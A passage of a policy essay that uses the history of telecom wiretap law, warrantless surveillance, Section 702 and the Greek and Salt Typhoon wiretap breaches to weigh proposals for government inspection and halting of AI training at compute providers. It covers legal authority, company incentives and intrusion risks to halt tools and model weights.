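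Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI development. They argue that waiting would be worse for both liberty and safety, because controlling dangerous AI after developers have released it would take much more invasive measures, if it were possible at all. That is a reasonable argument for limited early measures, but their list also includes tracking the location of key researchers and monitoring the computers they work on, which goes well beyond being able to turn off a data centre. The argument for building early also leaves open which official or court should be able to order a halt.

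### Whether a ready ability draws new uses

Opponents of building the ability in advance argue that once an ability exists, it is hard to confine to its first purpose. In the car case, the company had the ability to listen to a car's occupants to help customers recover stolen cars, but the FBI noticed that it could use the same ability for surveillance.

Building the ability in advance also weakens one of a company's legal defences. In *New York Telephone*, the majority relied partly on how little work the order involved, and Apple's best argument was that it would have to create something new. A company that has already built the tool at the government's command can't argue that an order requires much work or a new creation, since each use takes only a few minutes of an employee's time. The remaining protection has to come from the law governing when the ability may be used.

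CALEA's extension to broadband is the best test of how far this goes. The FCC made the change in 2005 without a new act of Congress, although the House committee had said in 1994 that internet service providers were outside the law. The FCC relied on a clause in CALEA's definition of a carrier that lets the agency include a service that replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service". It reasoned that broadband had replaced the dial-up connections people used to make over their telephone lines. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, and other groups challenged the decision, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006 by two votes to one.

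Defenders of the extension can argue that it only preserved an existing ability. If people make their calls over the internet, a law that covers only traditional telephone lines will gradually stop working, which is the problem CALEA was meant to solve. Critics can answer that a broadband connection carries much more than calls, and that Congress had considered the internet and excluded it. The two sides are measuring different things. Police officers' ability to listen to a suspect's conversations changed little in 2005, but the number of systems with a built-in means of interception grew a great deal.

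In either case, the extension applied the duty to build to new systems without giving the police new grounds for a wiretap. They still needed the same orders as before. The number of criminal wiretaps fell by more than half in the decade to 2025, while the duty on broadband providers stayed in place. The high cost of each wiretap may help to explain why having the capability already built did not lead to more of them. The decline is only partly reassuring, because the count leaves out foreign intelligence surveillance and most pen registers.

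The duty to build has not spread everywhere, either. The FBI later sought a wider law, known as "CALEA II", but the Obama administration dropped the idea. Apple cited press reports that the draft included fines and deadlines for companies. In an August 2015 email, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, Robert Litt, wrote that although the mood in Congress was hostile, "it could turn in the event of a terrorist attack", and he saw value in keeping options open until then. After the San Bernardino attack less than four months later, the government went to court rather than to Congress.

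Supporters of building the ability in advance can also use that history to argue that refusing to build it does not stop the government from asking for more, because it can ask a judge instead. The order in *New York Telephone* concerned spare telephone lines, and 39 years later the government relied on that case to demand new software from Apple. A statute at least lets legislators set the limits in public, as they did for encryption in 1994. The broadband extension suggests that they should also decide who can change those limits later. To keep a duty on compute providers narrow, Congress could avoid giving a regulator a clause like the one the FCC used.

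### Nvidia's refusal

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building such controls into its products. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, says that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia objected to proposed controls that could disable chips remotely "without user knowledge and consent", and noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar depend on its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company called such controls "permanent flaws" and "a gift to hackers", and urged American policymakers to abandon proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware.

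Nvidia had commercial reasons to say this. It published the statement in English and Chinese shortly after China's cyber regulator summoned its executives. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

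The accusation shows a limit of separating ability from authority by law. An American customer might accept a kill switch that only an American judge could activate, but a Chinese customer has little reason to trust that judge and would probably see the switch as a weapon whatever the statute said. Buyers abroad may be much more reassured by proof that no such switch exists than by legal limits on its use.

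Some of Nvidia's objections apply less to compute providers than to chips. A provider can stop a workload from its own control systems without changing the hardware, and such a tool would not affect a hospital's scanner. The provider could also fix a flaw in the tool more easily than a chipmaker could fix one in chips it had already sold. Security remains a concern, because an intruder who took over a large provider's halt mechanism might be able to stop thousands of customers' workloads at once, and intruders have misused built-in wiretap systems before. If a public law modelled on CALEA required the ability, customers would at least know it existed, but they could refuse it only by moving their work to a provider the law did not cover.

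## Has the separation restrained the government?

Once a carrier can tap any line, the main protection against the government is the law on when it may have a line tapped. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials got around that kind of law. The president authorised surveillance without the usual court orders, and FBI staff obtained phone records by promising subpoenas that in most cases nobody had requested.

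### Surveillance on the president's authority

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, to intercept calls and emails without going to the FISA court if they entered or left the United States and the agency believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected records of phone calls and internet traffic in bulk, so most people in those records were under no suspicion. The ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016), a catalogue entry for the government's own review, also lists location information. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days.

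The NSA needed the carriers' help because the carriers owned the cables and the calling records. It asked them for access to traffic on their networks and for copies of the records, and the government regularly sent them letters assuring them that this was legal. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2007 that every letter said the president had authorised the work. All but one also said the Attorney General had found it lawful. The other letter, which covered less than 60 days, said the White House counsel, the president's own lawyer, had found it lawful.

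The odd letter fits the events of March 2004. The Justice Department had decided that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis, and James Comey, who was acting as Attorney General while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to approve its renewal. Bush renewed it anyway, with the White House counsel's signature in place of the Attorney General's. He agreed to changes only after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. Under the Wiretap Act, certification by the White House counsel does not protect a carrier. A careful reader at a carrier could have noticed the different signatory without knowing anything about the surveillance.

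The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The following month the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Some of its best evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic into a locked room he believed the NSA controlled. The government asked the court to dismiss the case to protect state secrets. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker let the case continue, and held that no reasonable company could have thought surveillance on the alleged scale was legal.

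An appeal was still pending in July 2008, when Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. The Act required judges to dismiss a lawsuit against a company if the Attorney General certified that the company had helped with a presidential counter-terrorism programme between September 2001 and January 2007, after receiving a written request. The request had to say that the president had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The Act did not specify who had to decide this, so even the White House counsel's assurance could count. Judges could review whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the surveillance had been legal. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

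Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and that secrecy rules prevented them from defending themselves in court. They also feared that companies facing lawsuits would refuse to help in the next emergency. The secrecy argument is strong, because a company that cannot show a judge its letters can hardly prove that it relied on them. But a carrier that had lost the government's goodwill by asking for a court order ended up no better off legally than one that had accepted the letters.

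The 2008 Act also required the inspectors general of the agencies involved to conduct a comprehensive review (Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program*, 2009). The New York Times summarised their findings as too little legal review at the start and unclear results (quoted in Office of Nancy Pelosi, *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program*, 2009). The investigators interviewed more than 200 people, but *Gov't Report* (Democracy Now!, 2009) noted that Ashcroft and John Yoo, the Justice Department lawyer who wrote the early legal opinions, refused to speak to them.

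The official decision failed first. The "exclusive means" rule was still in force, but the president's lawyers argued that his powers as commander-in-chief and Congress's vote to use force against al-Qaeda allowed him to act outside FISA and the Wiretap Act. Most of the carriers the NSA approached then did not insist on an order. Later review produced a public account but no final judgment on whether the programme was lawful. Two district judges found parts of it unlawful, but appeals courts overturned both rulings on other grounds.

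CALEA does not appear to have been the cause. Klein described splitters, which copy everything passing through a fibre-optic cable, and the bulk calling records came from the carriers' own business systems. CALEA equipment, by contrast, isolates one subscriber's communications. The government has never published a full account of how each company delivered individual phone calls, so the switches may have been used in some cases. But the NSA could have done most of what is publicly known even if Congress had never passed CALEA.

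### Phone records without legal process

The second episode began in the FBI's New York office, where a fraud analyst from a telephone company was helping agents trace the September 11 hijackers' calls. At first the agents gave the analyst grand jury subpoenas. Later they began to give the analyst "exigent letters", which cited an emergency and promised that a subpoena would follow. In 2003 several of the New York staff moved to FBI headquarters to help set up a unit for analysing phone records, and they brought the practice with them.

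Three phone companies placed employees in the new unit's offices, where they could search their employers' databases on request. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) does not name the companies because their contracts with the FBI were classified. Between March 2003 and November 2006, the unit issued at least 722 exigent letters covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Fine told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) that many of the letters involved no emergency. In most cases, nobody had requested the subpoena that the letter described as already on its way.

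Agents also asked for records on at least 3,500 numbers without a letter, by email, by phone, in person or on post-it notes. Sometimes a phone company employee would check a number and tell an agent what the records contained, or invite the agent to look at the screen. Both sides called these checks "sneak peeks", and one senior FBI official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room". Some requests gave no dates, so the FBI received records for much longer periods than it needed. It put many of the records into databases that staff across the government could search.

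The informality affected other safeguards too. In three leak investigations, agents sought reporters' phone records without the Attorney General's approval required by federal rules, and in two they got records. One set stayed in an FBI database for more than three years. Fine's office also checked 37 applications to the FISA court that involved numbers from the informal requests. It found five false statements under oath about how the FBI had obtained its information. The Justice Department judged that none of them would have changed the court's decision, but it notified the court.

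The FBI could easily have obtained these records lawfully with national security letters, which need only a senior FBI official's signature. Agents skipped even that step, along with the internal legal check and written reasons that come with a proper letter. When Fine's investigators asked FBI staff why they had signed letters they knew to be false, some said they thought somebody else had reviewed the letters, and others said the phone companies accepted them.

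The companies' employees were no more sceptical. FBI staff thought of them as part of the team, and employees of all three companies sometimes drafted the exigent letters themselves for an agent to sign. As in a CALEA wiretap, a company employee took part in every request, but these employees worked in the FBI's office under FBI contracts and had stopped asking for the paperwork. The companies relied on the agents, who in turn took the companies' acceptance of the letters as a sign that they were in order.

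Internal review also failed for years. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop them. About three years after the practice began, the lawyers revised the letters' wording and approved their continued use. In 2006 the FBI issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records it already had, although the law does not allow retroactive approval. The FBI did not mention in any of the 11 that it already had the records.

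An audit ended the practice. Congress had ordered it when renewing the Patriot Act, the main counter-terrorism law passed after the attacks, and Fine's office published the first findings in March 2007. The FBI then banned exigent letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It also deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters. Fine considered these corrections reasonable and blamed the original failures on managers at every level.

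In the searches that Fine described, the employees looked up records that their companies already kept, without using CALEA equipment or tapping anyone's calls. This makes the episode more relevant to compute providers than a wiretapping scandal would be, because a provider's employee could read out a customer's chip usage from the billing records as casually as a list of calls. That risk exists even without a new inspection system, so a law that covered only the new system would not remove it.

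### Where the limits held

Neither episode involved the ordinary criminal wiretaps for which Congress wrote CALEA. The public record contains no comparable pattern of carriers switching on criminal taps without orders. Police have a practical reason to follow the rules, since they usually want to use the recordings in court, where a defence lawyer will examine the order. Intelligence agencies mostly want information, and the people they watch rarely find out. But the record is incomplete, because carriers keep their own logs of each activation and no outside body regularly checks those logs against court orders.

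A court order can also be a poor safeguard when judges grant it too easily. In 2015, USA Today reported that a single judge in Riverside County, California, had approved several times as many wiretaps in a year as any other judge in the country. The district attorney had let assistants approve the applications, although the Wiretap Act gives that job to the chief prosecutor. Federal prosecutors doubted that the taps were legal and avoided using them in their own cases. The orders were authentic and signed by a judge, so the carriers' check for forgeries and errors would not have found anything wrong.

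Some companies refused unlawful or doubtful requests. Joseph Nacchio, then head of the phone company Qwest, turned down the NSA's request for customers' calling records after the September 11 attacks. His lawyer later said that Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, and refused when he learned it did not. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey orders for foreign intelligence surveillance under a temporary law, and took its objections to the FISA court. The court held in 2008 that it could still enforce orders issued before the law expired, and a higher court upheld its decision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes the case without naming the company.

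The NSA programme also came under court supervision, as the government moved its collection to FISA court orders in stages between 2004 and January 2007. Together with the FBI's corrections, this is good evidence that legal control can be restored. But the warrantless programme ran for more than four years before the public heard of it. The FBI used exigent letters for about as long before the audit, and deleting records does not undo an investigation that has already used them.

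### The fight over Section 702

The Act that gave the carriers immunity also created Section 702 of FISA, which made much of the earlier surveillance legal. Agencies used it against 349,823 foreign targets in 2025, according to the official estimate cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

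Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continued. A transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and in March the FISA court had approved another year of collection. The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that the approval lasts until March 17, 2027. Congress may restore the law through the annual defence bill, but as of November 18 negotiators had not decided whether to include it. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defence bill for this, and want a court order before anyone searches for Americans' private messages.

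Six days before the law expired, two Republican committee chairmen in the Senate, Tom Cotton and Charles Grassley, urged the administration to identify other means of collecting the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorising surveillance. Such an order would again substitute the president's authority for a statute that Congress had let lapse. Whether it would violate the rest of FISA would depend on its terms.

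The FBI's searches show how internal rules can both work and fail. The FBI's count of searches for Americans' information fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. In April 2024 Congress wrote into law a requirement that agents record their reasons for a search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Four months later, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search the data without those searches being counted. The FISA court disclosed this in a March 2025 opinion, and the Brennan Center describes it as a systematic violation of the new law. The large fall since 2022 is probably real, because the FBI had already tightened its procedures, but its exact size can't be determined from the published figures.

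The problem seems to have continued. On March 17, 2026, the FISA court issued another opinion, which is still secret. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has read it, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. According to VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), WIRED reported that the court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Baratta (2026) reported in September that the government had then missed the legal deadline for declassifying the opinion. Members of Congress can read the opinion in secret, but the public cannot see how the agencies used the law while Congress debates whether to renew it.

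In February 2025 a federal judge went further than Congress, ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government generally needs a warrant for each search that uses an American's name or other identifier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, no court had reached this conclusion before, and the case is on appeal.

These searches take place in the government's own databases, after the companies have handed over the messages. No company employee is present to ask for an order, so the division between company and government no longer protects anyone. The same would happen if compute providers regularly sent copies of their customers' data to an agency. A law could require the providers' staff to check every request for new data and still leave officials free to search what they had already received.

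### The provider's reasons to comply

A carrier's refusal is supposed to stop an unlawful order, but the carrier usually has more to lose by refusing than by complying. A company that disobeys a Section 702 order risks a fine of $250,000 a day (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). A company that obeys is protected from lawsuits, and that protection continues for existing orders even though the section has expired. A company can challenge an order in the FISA court, which has 30 days to decide, so refusal need not mean breaking the law. But when its lawyers think an order is probably unlawful and are not certain, refusing could be expensive if they are wrong, while a company that complies may pay nothing even if they are right, as the carriers found in 2008.

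Immunity makes sense when a company obeys a court order that later turns out to be flawed, because the judge has taken responsibility for the decision. It is harder to justify when the only assurance comes from the officials who want the data, because immunity then removes the company's own legal risk, which is one of the few things that would make it question the request.

Even a successful challenge may not settle the matter, because Congress can change the law. In 2022 the FISA court ruled that a company did not have to help with Section 702 surveillance because it fell outside the legal definition of a communications provider, and the higher court agreed. Press reports identified the company as a data centre. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition to include other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with some exceptions. Goitein (2026),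 a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies. The refusal arguably still worked as it should, since the government had to ask Congress for a power it did not have.

Money can matter as much as law in a company's decision to refuse the government. Nacchio claimed that Qwest lost government contracts because it had refused the NSA. He made the claim while defending himself against insider-trading charges, and no court found it to be true. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. But even an unproven claim can influence other executives, who have to guess how an agency will react. Money can also lead carriers to refuse. In 2008 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that phone companies had cut off FBI surveillance lines because the bureau had not paid its bills.

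The largest compute providers do a lot of business with the government. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. Providers may also need export licences for advanced chips, permits for new data centres and approval for mergers. An official would not need to threaten openly to withhold any of these, because the company's lawyers and sales staff already know about them. A large provider could afford to fight an order in court more easily than a small one, but it might also have more contracts to protect.

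The provider's incentives would also depend on what the government wanted. A secret inspection would do the provider little harm, so it would be easy to agree to, as with the phone records. A halt would reduce the provider's revenue and anger a customer, which gives it a stronger reason to demand a valid order. But Google and Microsoft develop their own AI models and also rent computing power to other developers, so either might be less inclined to question an order that stopped a rival's training run.

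## Has the separation kept out intruders and insiders?

A legal limit on wiretapping restrains people who intend to obey it and deters others who fear prosecution. A hacker working abroad for a foreign government has little reason to fear an American court, and an employee who secretly helps one will ignore the requirement for a court order. Protection against both depends on the carrier's own security, which failed in Greece in 2004 and again in the United States in a series of break-ins that became public in 2024.

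### Vodafone Greece

On January 24, 2005, a telephone switch belonging to Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile company, began failing to deliver some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson, which made the switch, to find out why. Ericsson discovered that somebody had planted software in the network to copy phone calls using the switches' own wiretapping function.

*The Athens Affair*, by the Greek computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. The taps began in August 2004, around the opening of the Athens Olympics, and covered about 100 phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy. The software sent a copy of each call to mobile phones that the intruders had set up. It ran for about seven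 months, and Vodafone found it only because the intruders made a mistake while updating it.

Vodafone had the wiretapping function because it came with a software upgrade in early 2003. Ericsson sold a separate program for managing lawful taps, but Vodafone had not bought it. Greek police needed a warrant to tap a phone, but the decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only on March 10, 2005, the day Vodafone's chief executive told the government about the illegal taps. The network could therefore tap calls for two years before either the company or the state was ready to carry out lawful taps.

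The missing program would normally have let an auditor check for illegal taps. A carrier's staff enter each court-ordered tap in it, and an auditor can compare those entries with the taps running in the switch. Any tap without a matching entry is probably illegal. Vodafone had no entries to compare, but the check might have failed anyway, because the intruders' software hid its list of tapped numbers from the rest of the switch. The software also hid itself from staff who checked which programs were running, and it could turn off the command log and the alarm that should have warned them. The intruders could control this evidence because the logs were on the machine they had taken over.

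Some evidence survived because each switch regularly saved copies of its own programs and data. Ericsson found the list of tapped numbers in those copies. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the two companies could have discovered the intrusion much earlier if they had examined the information they had. Vodafone lost much of the other evidence. It kept command logs for only five days because billing data needed the storage space. In July 2005, during the investigation, it upgraded two servers and wiped their records of who had logged in. It also destroyed a site's visitor books under its usual retention policy.

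These losses made it much harder to tell whether an insider was responsible. The software required rare expertise, but many people in Athens had it because a Greek contractor had worked on Ericsson's switches for 15 years. Help from inside Vodafone would have made the early stages easier, but Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence of it. By July 2007, investigators had not identified the culprits.

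Greece's communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. Prevelakis and Spinellis warned that scapegoating the phone company encourages others to hide their own break-ins. That risk is real, but a company that faces no fine when its records disappear has little reason to spend money on keeping them.

The American rule that a carrier's employee must check the order and sign a record would probably not have stopped the taps in Greece. The rule applies when somebody asks the carrier for a tap, and the intruders never asked.

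### Salt Typhoon

The Wall Street Journal reported in the autumn of 2024 that Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into American phone and internet companies. In a joint statement on November 13, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, confirmed that hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information covered by court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

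Three weeks later, a senior FBI official told reporters that the hackers had reached the systems carriers maintain under CALEA, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). But these systems were one of several targets, and not necessarily where the hackers first got in. At two of the companies, investigators found the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system.

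The official would not say which foreign intelligence surveillance the hackers had been able to see. The loss could be serious, because CALEA equipment is also used to carry out FISA orders. A foreign spy service that obtained the list of lines under surveillance would learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered and which it had not.

It is also unclear whether the hackers used the wiretap equipment to listen to anyone. The official said they had targeted the calls and texts of a small number of people, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), but they could have done this without it. Officials at the briefing declined to say how many companies or people the hackers had affected. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American companies, Fortune (2024) reported. Many of the systems had not kept adequate logs, as in Greece,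 so investigators may never answer some of these questions. CISA's Jeff Greene said, "we cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted".

The FBI's account supports the conclusion that the wiretap systems gave the hackers something valuable to steal once they were inside. Some critics blamed CALEA for more than the evidence supports. Susan Landau, a cybersecurity professor at Tufts University, wrote before the FBI briefing that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from the law (Landau (2024), in *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen*). The privacy group EPIC attributed the hackers' success to the system CALEA required.

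Later findings mostly concern how the hackers got in and how exposed the networks were. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) cited a joint advisory from the NSA and other agencies in stating that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. In August 2026, a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States, despite years of federal efforts to remove them. One of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, according to DiMolfetta's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026). This may point to the carrier's involvement, but a network can carry a hacker's traffic without its owner taking part.

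A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 became public on November 19, 2026, after EPIC sued. It had warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks two years before the break-ins came to light. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hack. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher (*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, 2026) that the hackers had not got in through one of the main weaknesses the report identified, an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals. One said they had used it only for some early scouting. Broader security standards might still have helped, since the flaws the hackers did use were well known.

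A separate break-in reached the government's side of the system. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* reports that the network held the results of pen register surveillance and personal information about people under investigation. The intruders had used the systems of an internet provider's supplier. Insurance Journal's version of the Bloomberg story says the notice to Congress did not name a suspect, so it is unknown whether the break-in was connected to Salt Typhoon. The information carriers had already delivered would have been at risk even if every carrier had protected its switches perfectly.

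### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

Section 105 of CALEA governs who may activate a tap within a carrier's "switching premises". On January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that the section also required carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception, including by foreign hackers.

Under the ruling, which took effect immediately, carriers were unlikely to comply without basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring more than a password to log in. They also had to apply these precautions throughout the company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer or a supplier and then move to the wiretap system. A separate proposal would have required many kinds of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

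Three trade associations for phone, mobile and cable companies asked the FCC to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the commission voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority gave legal and practical reasons.

Its main legal objection was that section 105 covers interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, whereas the ruling covered the whole network. The majority also argued that "interception" means acquiring communications while they are being sent, so a duty to prevent it does not extend to everything a company stores. Finally, it said that the FCC can enforce its own rules under CALEA but that Congress left enforcement of the statute itself to the courts, so the FCC should have proposed a rule and invited comments before imposing new duties.

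On practical grounds, the majority considered the ruling too vague to tell carriers which weaknesses to fix first, and too rigid because it treated large and small carriers alike. It preferred voluntary cooperation, and noted that carriers had agreed to fix known flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats. Its evidence for these improvements came largely from a letter by the associations that wanted the ruling withdrawn. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the associations welcomed the decision to withdraw it and argued that carriers need to be able to adapt quickly.

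Anna Gomez, who dissented, read section 105 as requiring carriers to keep unauthorised people out. She thought that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop hackers working for a foreign state, and that without a standard nobody could later determine whether a carrier had done enough. She had proposed developing clearer requirements through the normal rulemaking process, but her colleagues declined.

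The majority had the stronger reading of the words "switching premises". But if hackers enter elsewhere and then move to the wiretap system, as the FBI found at two companies, a duty limited to the switching premises does not cover the places where an attack begins. The objection about procedure does not explain why the FCC also dropped the proposed rules, since public comment on them could have resolved that objection. The majority said it preferred narrower rules for particular risks, such as those it had recently adopted for undersea cables.

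The FCC published the withdrawal in the Federal Register on December 15, 2025. The decision withdrew only the ruling and the proposal, so the FCC's older rules on checking orders and recording taps are still in force.

### Whether built access adds risk

Computer scientists had warned for years that wiretap equipment would attract intruders. Spinellis writes in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that when *The Athens Affair* came out, the security researcher Matt Blaze took the Greek case as evidence that built-in interception functions invite abuse. Another researcher, Steven Bellovin, agreed but also stressed the importance of logs and good procedures, which Spinellis had found badly lacking at Vodafone.

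They argue that, regardless of the law, a wiretapping function gives a switch one more part that can fail or be taken over by the wrong people. The function is also unusually useful to an intruder because it is designed to copy people's calls without their noticing.

Bellovin, Blaze and Landau also explained why companies might secure wiretapping software less well than their other software. A phone company quickly notices when its billing software fails, because it loses money. It doesn't need wiretapping software for its ordinary business, so it has less reason to pay for high quality. Few friendly experts examine the software, and criminals and spies who find a flaw keep it to themselves.

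There is some evidence for this. When large manufacturers submitted CALEA switches to the NSA for testing, which was required before the Defense Department could use them, the agency found security problems in every one. Dickie George, formerly a senior technical official at the NSA, told Landau this in 2011. The same year, she asked FCC staff whether their oversight of the switches included a systematic study of possible attacks. She recalls that they eventually answered, "Oh my God, we never thought about this." Both are her accounts of private conversations, and security testers often find flaws in complex equipment of any kind. The NSA result would be easier to interpret if we knew how switches without the wiretapping function had done.

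Landau argues that later changes made the systems easier to attack. Carriers can now send intercepted calls to the police over the internet instead of the dedicated lines they once used. Automation has removed many of the people who handled each tap, and a hacker may find it easier to fool a computer than to recruit an employee. Carriers store their lists of taps more centrally, and many small carriers depend on outside firms that serve several carriers. She acknowledges that she is partly inferring this, because the companies and the government have released few technical details.

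Carriers need strong internal controls whether or not a law requires them to support wiretaps, because they hold call records for billing and their engineers need access to the switches. Salt Typhoon stole large numbers of call records, and could have done so even if Congress had never passed CALEA. Lists of wiretaps also predate CALEA, since any company that carries out court orders has to keep some record of whom the orders concern. In the 1980s, phone companies kept databases of tapped lines in local offices, and a hacker got into those of Pacific Bell in California.

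This reply shows that removing built-in access would leave many dangers in place, but it does not show that built-in access adds none. In Greece, it fairly clearly added some. The intruders still had to write thousands of lines of software, but the switches already contained the function that copied the calls. The American case is harder to judge because the public does not know whether anyone listened through the CALEA equipment or how much of the target list the hackers copied.

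The Greek case also shows that the risk can spread beyond the companies legally required to provide interception. Vodafone received the interception function in an ordinary upgrade. Landau says the European standard behind it followed CALEA's requirements. A manufacturer that builds a function for one country may find it easier to include it everywhere, and some customers will then have it without the staff, software or laws to control it.

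Critics of built-in access propose two main alternatives. One is encryption that even the carrier cannot remove, which the FBI recommended to Americans after Salt Typhoon. It protects conversations from intruders, but also from a detective with a valid order. The other is for investigators to break into a suspect's device, as the FBI did with the San Bernardino iPhone. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, said on a Lawfare podcast that he had once been sceptical of this approach but it had worked better than he expected. Hacking individual devices avoids putting the same access point in every network, though it depends on investigators knowing about flaws that the manufacturer has not fixed.

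### Intruders in a data centre

For computing, the added risk depends mainly on whether the provider already has the ability to oversee it. A law that required only shallow inspections would mostly rely on billing records, which intruders can already try to steal and which the provider has its own reasons to keep accurate and secure.

Inspecting the content of a customer's work would add much more risk, because providers would have to make an exception to designs that keep out their own staff. Besides private data, an intruder might obtain a model's *weights*, the numbers a developer produces by training it. Someone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back. A single theft could give away the product of a whole training run, unlike a phone tap, which exposes only the calls made while it is running.

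A deep inspection tool would also have the weakness that Bellovin, Blaze and Landau described, since the provider might use it only a few times a year. Staff would have few chances to notice a fault or learn what normal use looks like. Providers could reduce this problem by testing the tool regularly, but each test would also open the access they are trying to protect.

Even a perfectly secure tool would leave a list of its targets. According to a Washington Post report that Landau quotes, Chinese hackers who broke into Google gained access to a database with years of information about American surveillance targets. Google had this information because it answered legal requests, which didn't require an interface built to CALEA's standards. A compute provider that carried out secret inspections would build up a similar list. An intruder could learn which AI developers the government suspected,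 and a developer that was warned could move its work or delete evidence.

Requiring providers to keep their ability to suspend customers would add little danger, because an intruder who gained control of their systems could already use it today. The risk would grow if the law required a single command that could stop many customers at once, or a connection that let officials send the command from outside. Either would give an intruder a quicker way to cause widespread damage.

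In 1997, a teenager got into a telephone switch over the internet and disabled the connection to the regional airport in Worcester, Massachusetts. The switch did not require proof of identity because its designers had assumed that only authorised people could reach it. The control tower and the main radio transmitter lost communication, and the airport closed for six hours. The airport was not busy, but a similar intrusion at a large compute provider might affect hospitals, banks and emergency services.

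A misused halt would be discovered much sooner than the Greek taps were, and the provider could then start restoring the service. But a few hours might be enough for an intruder who wanted disruption. A halt of one obscure workload could also be mistaken for an ordinary technical failure, especially if the person responsible worked for the provider and could alter its logs.

Employees are a particular concern because many of them need powerful access to keep a data centre running. A provider cannot remove all of this access, but it can avoid giving one person control of the inspection tool, the halt and the records of their use. The Greek case suggests keeping those records on a separate system. Prevelakis and Spinellis similarly recommended that phone networks use a monitoring computer with its own software that an intruder in the switch could not alter.

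A law for compute providers would also have to avoid the dispute over "switching premises". If it protected only the room or program that staff use for inspections and halts, an intruder could start with an employee's laptop or a supplier's account and work inward, much as Salt Typhoon did. Companies would object to a duty covering the provider's whole business, as the carriers did, on the grounds that it was too broad and too vague. Congress could define the duty's scope when it creates the ability to oversee computing, so that a regulator doesn't have to infer it from a few words of the statute after a break-in.

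## Which proposals would apply this split to AI computing?

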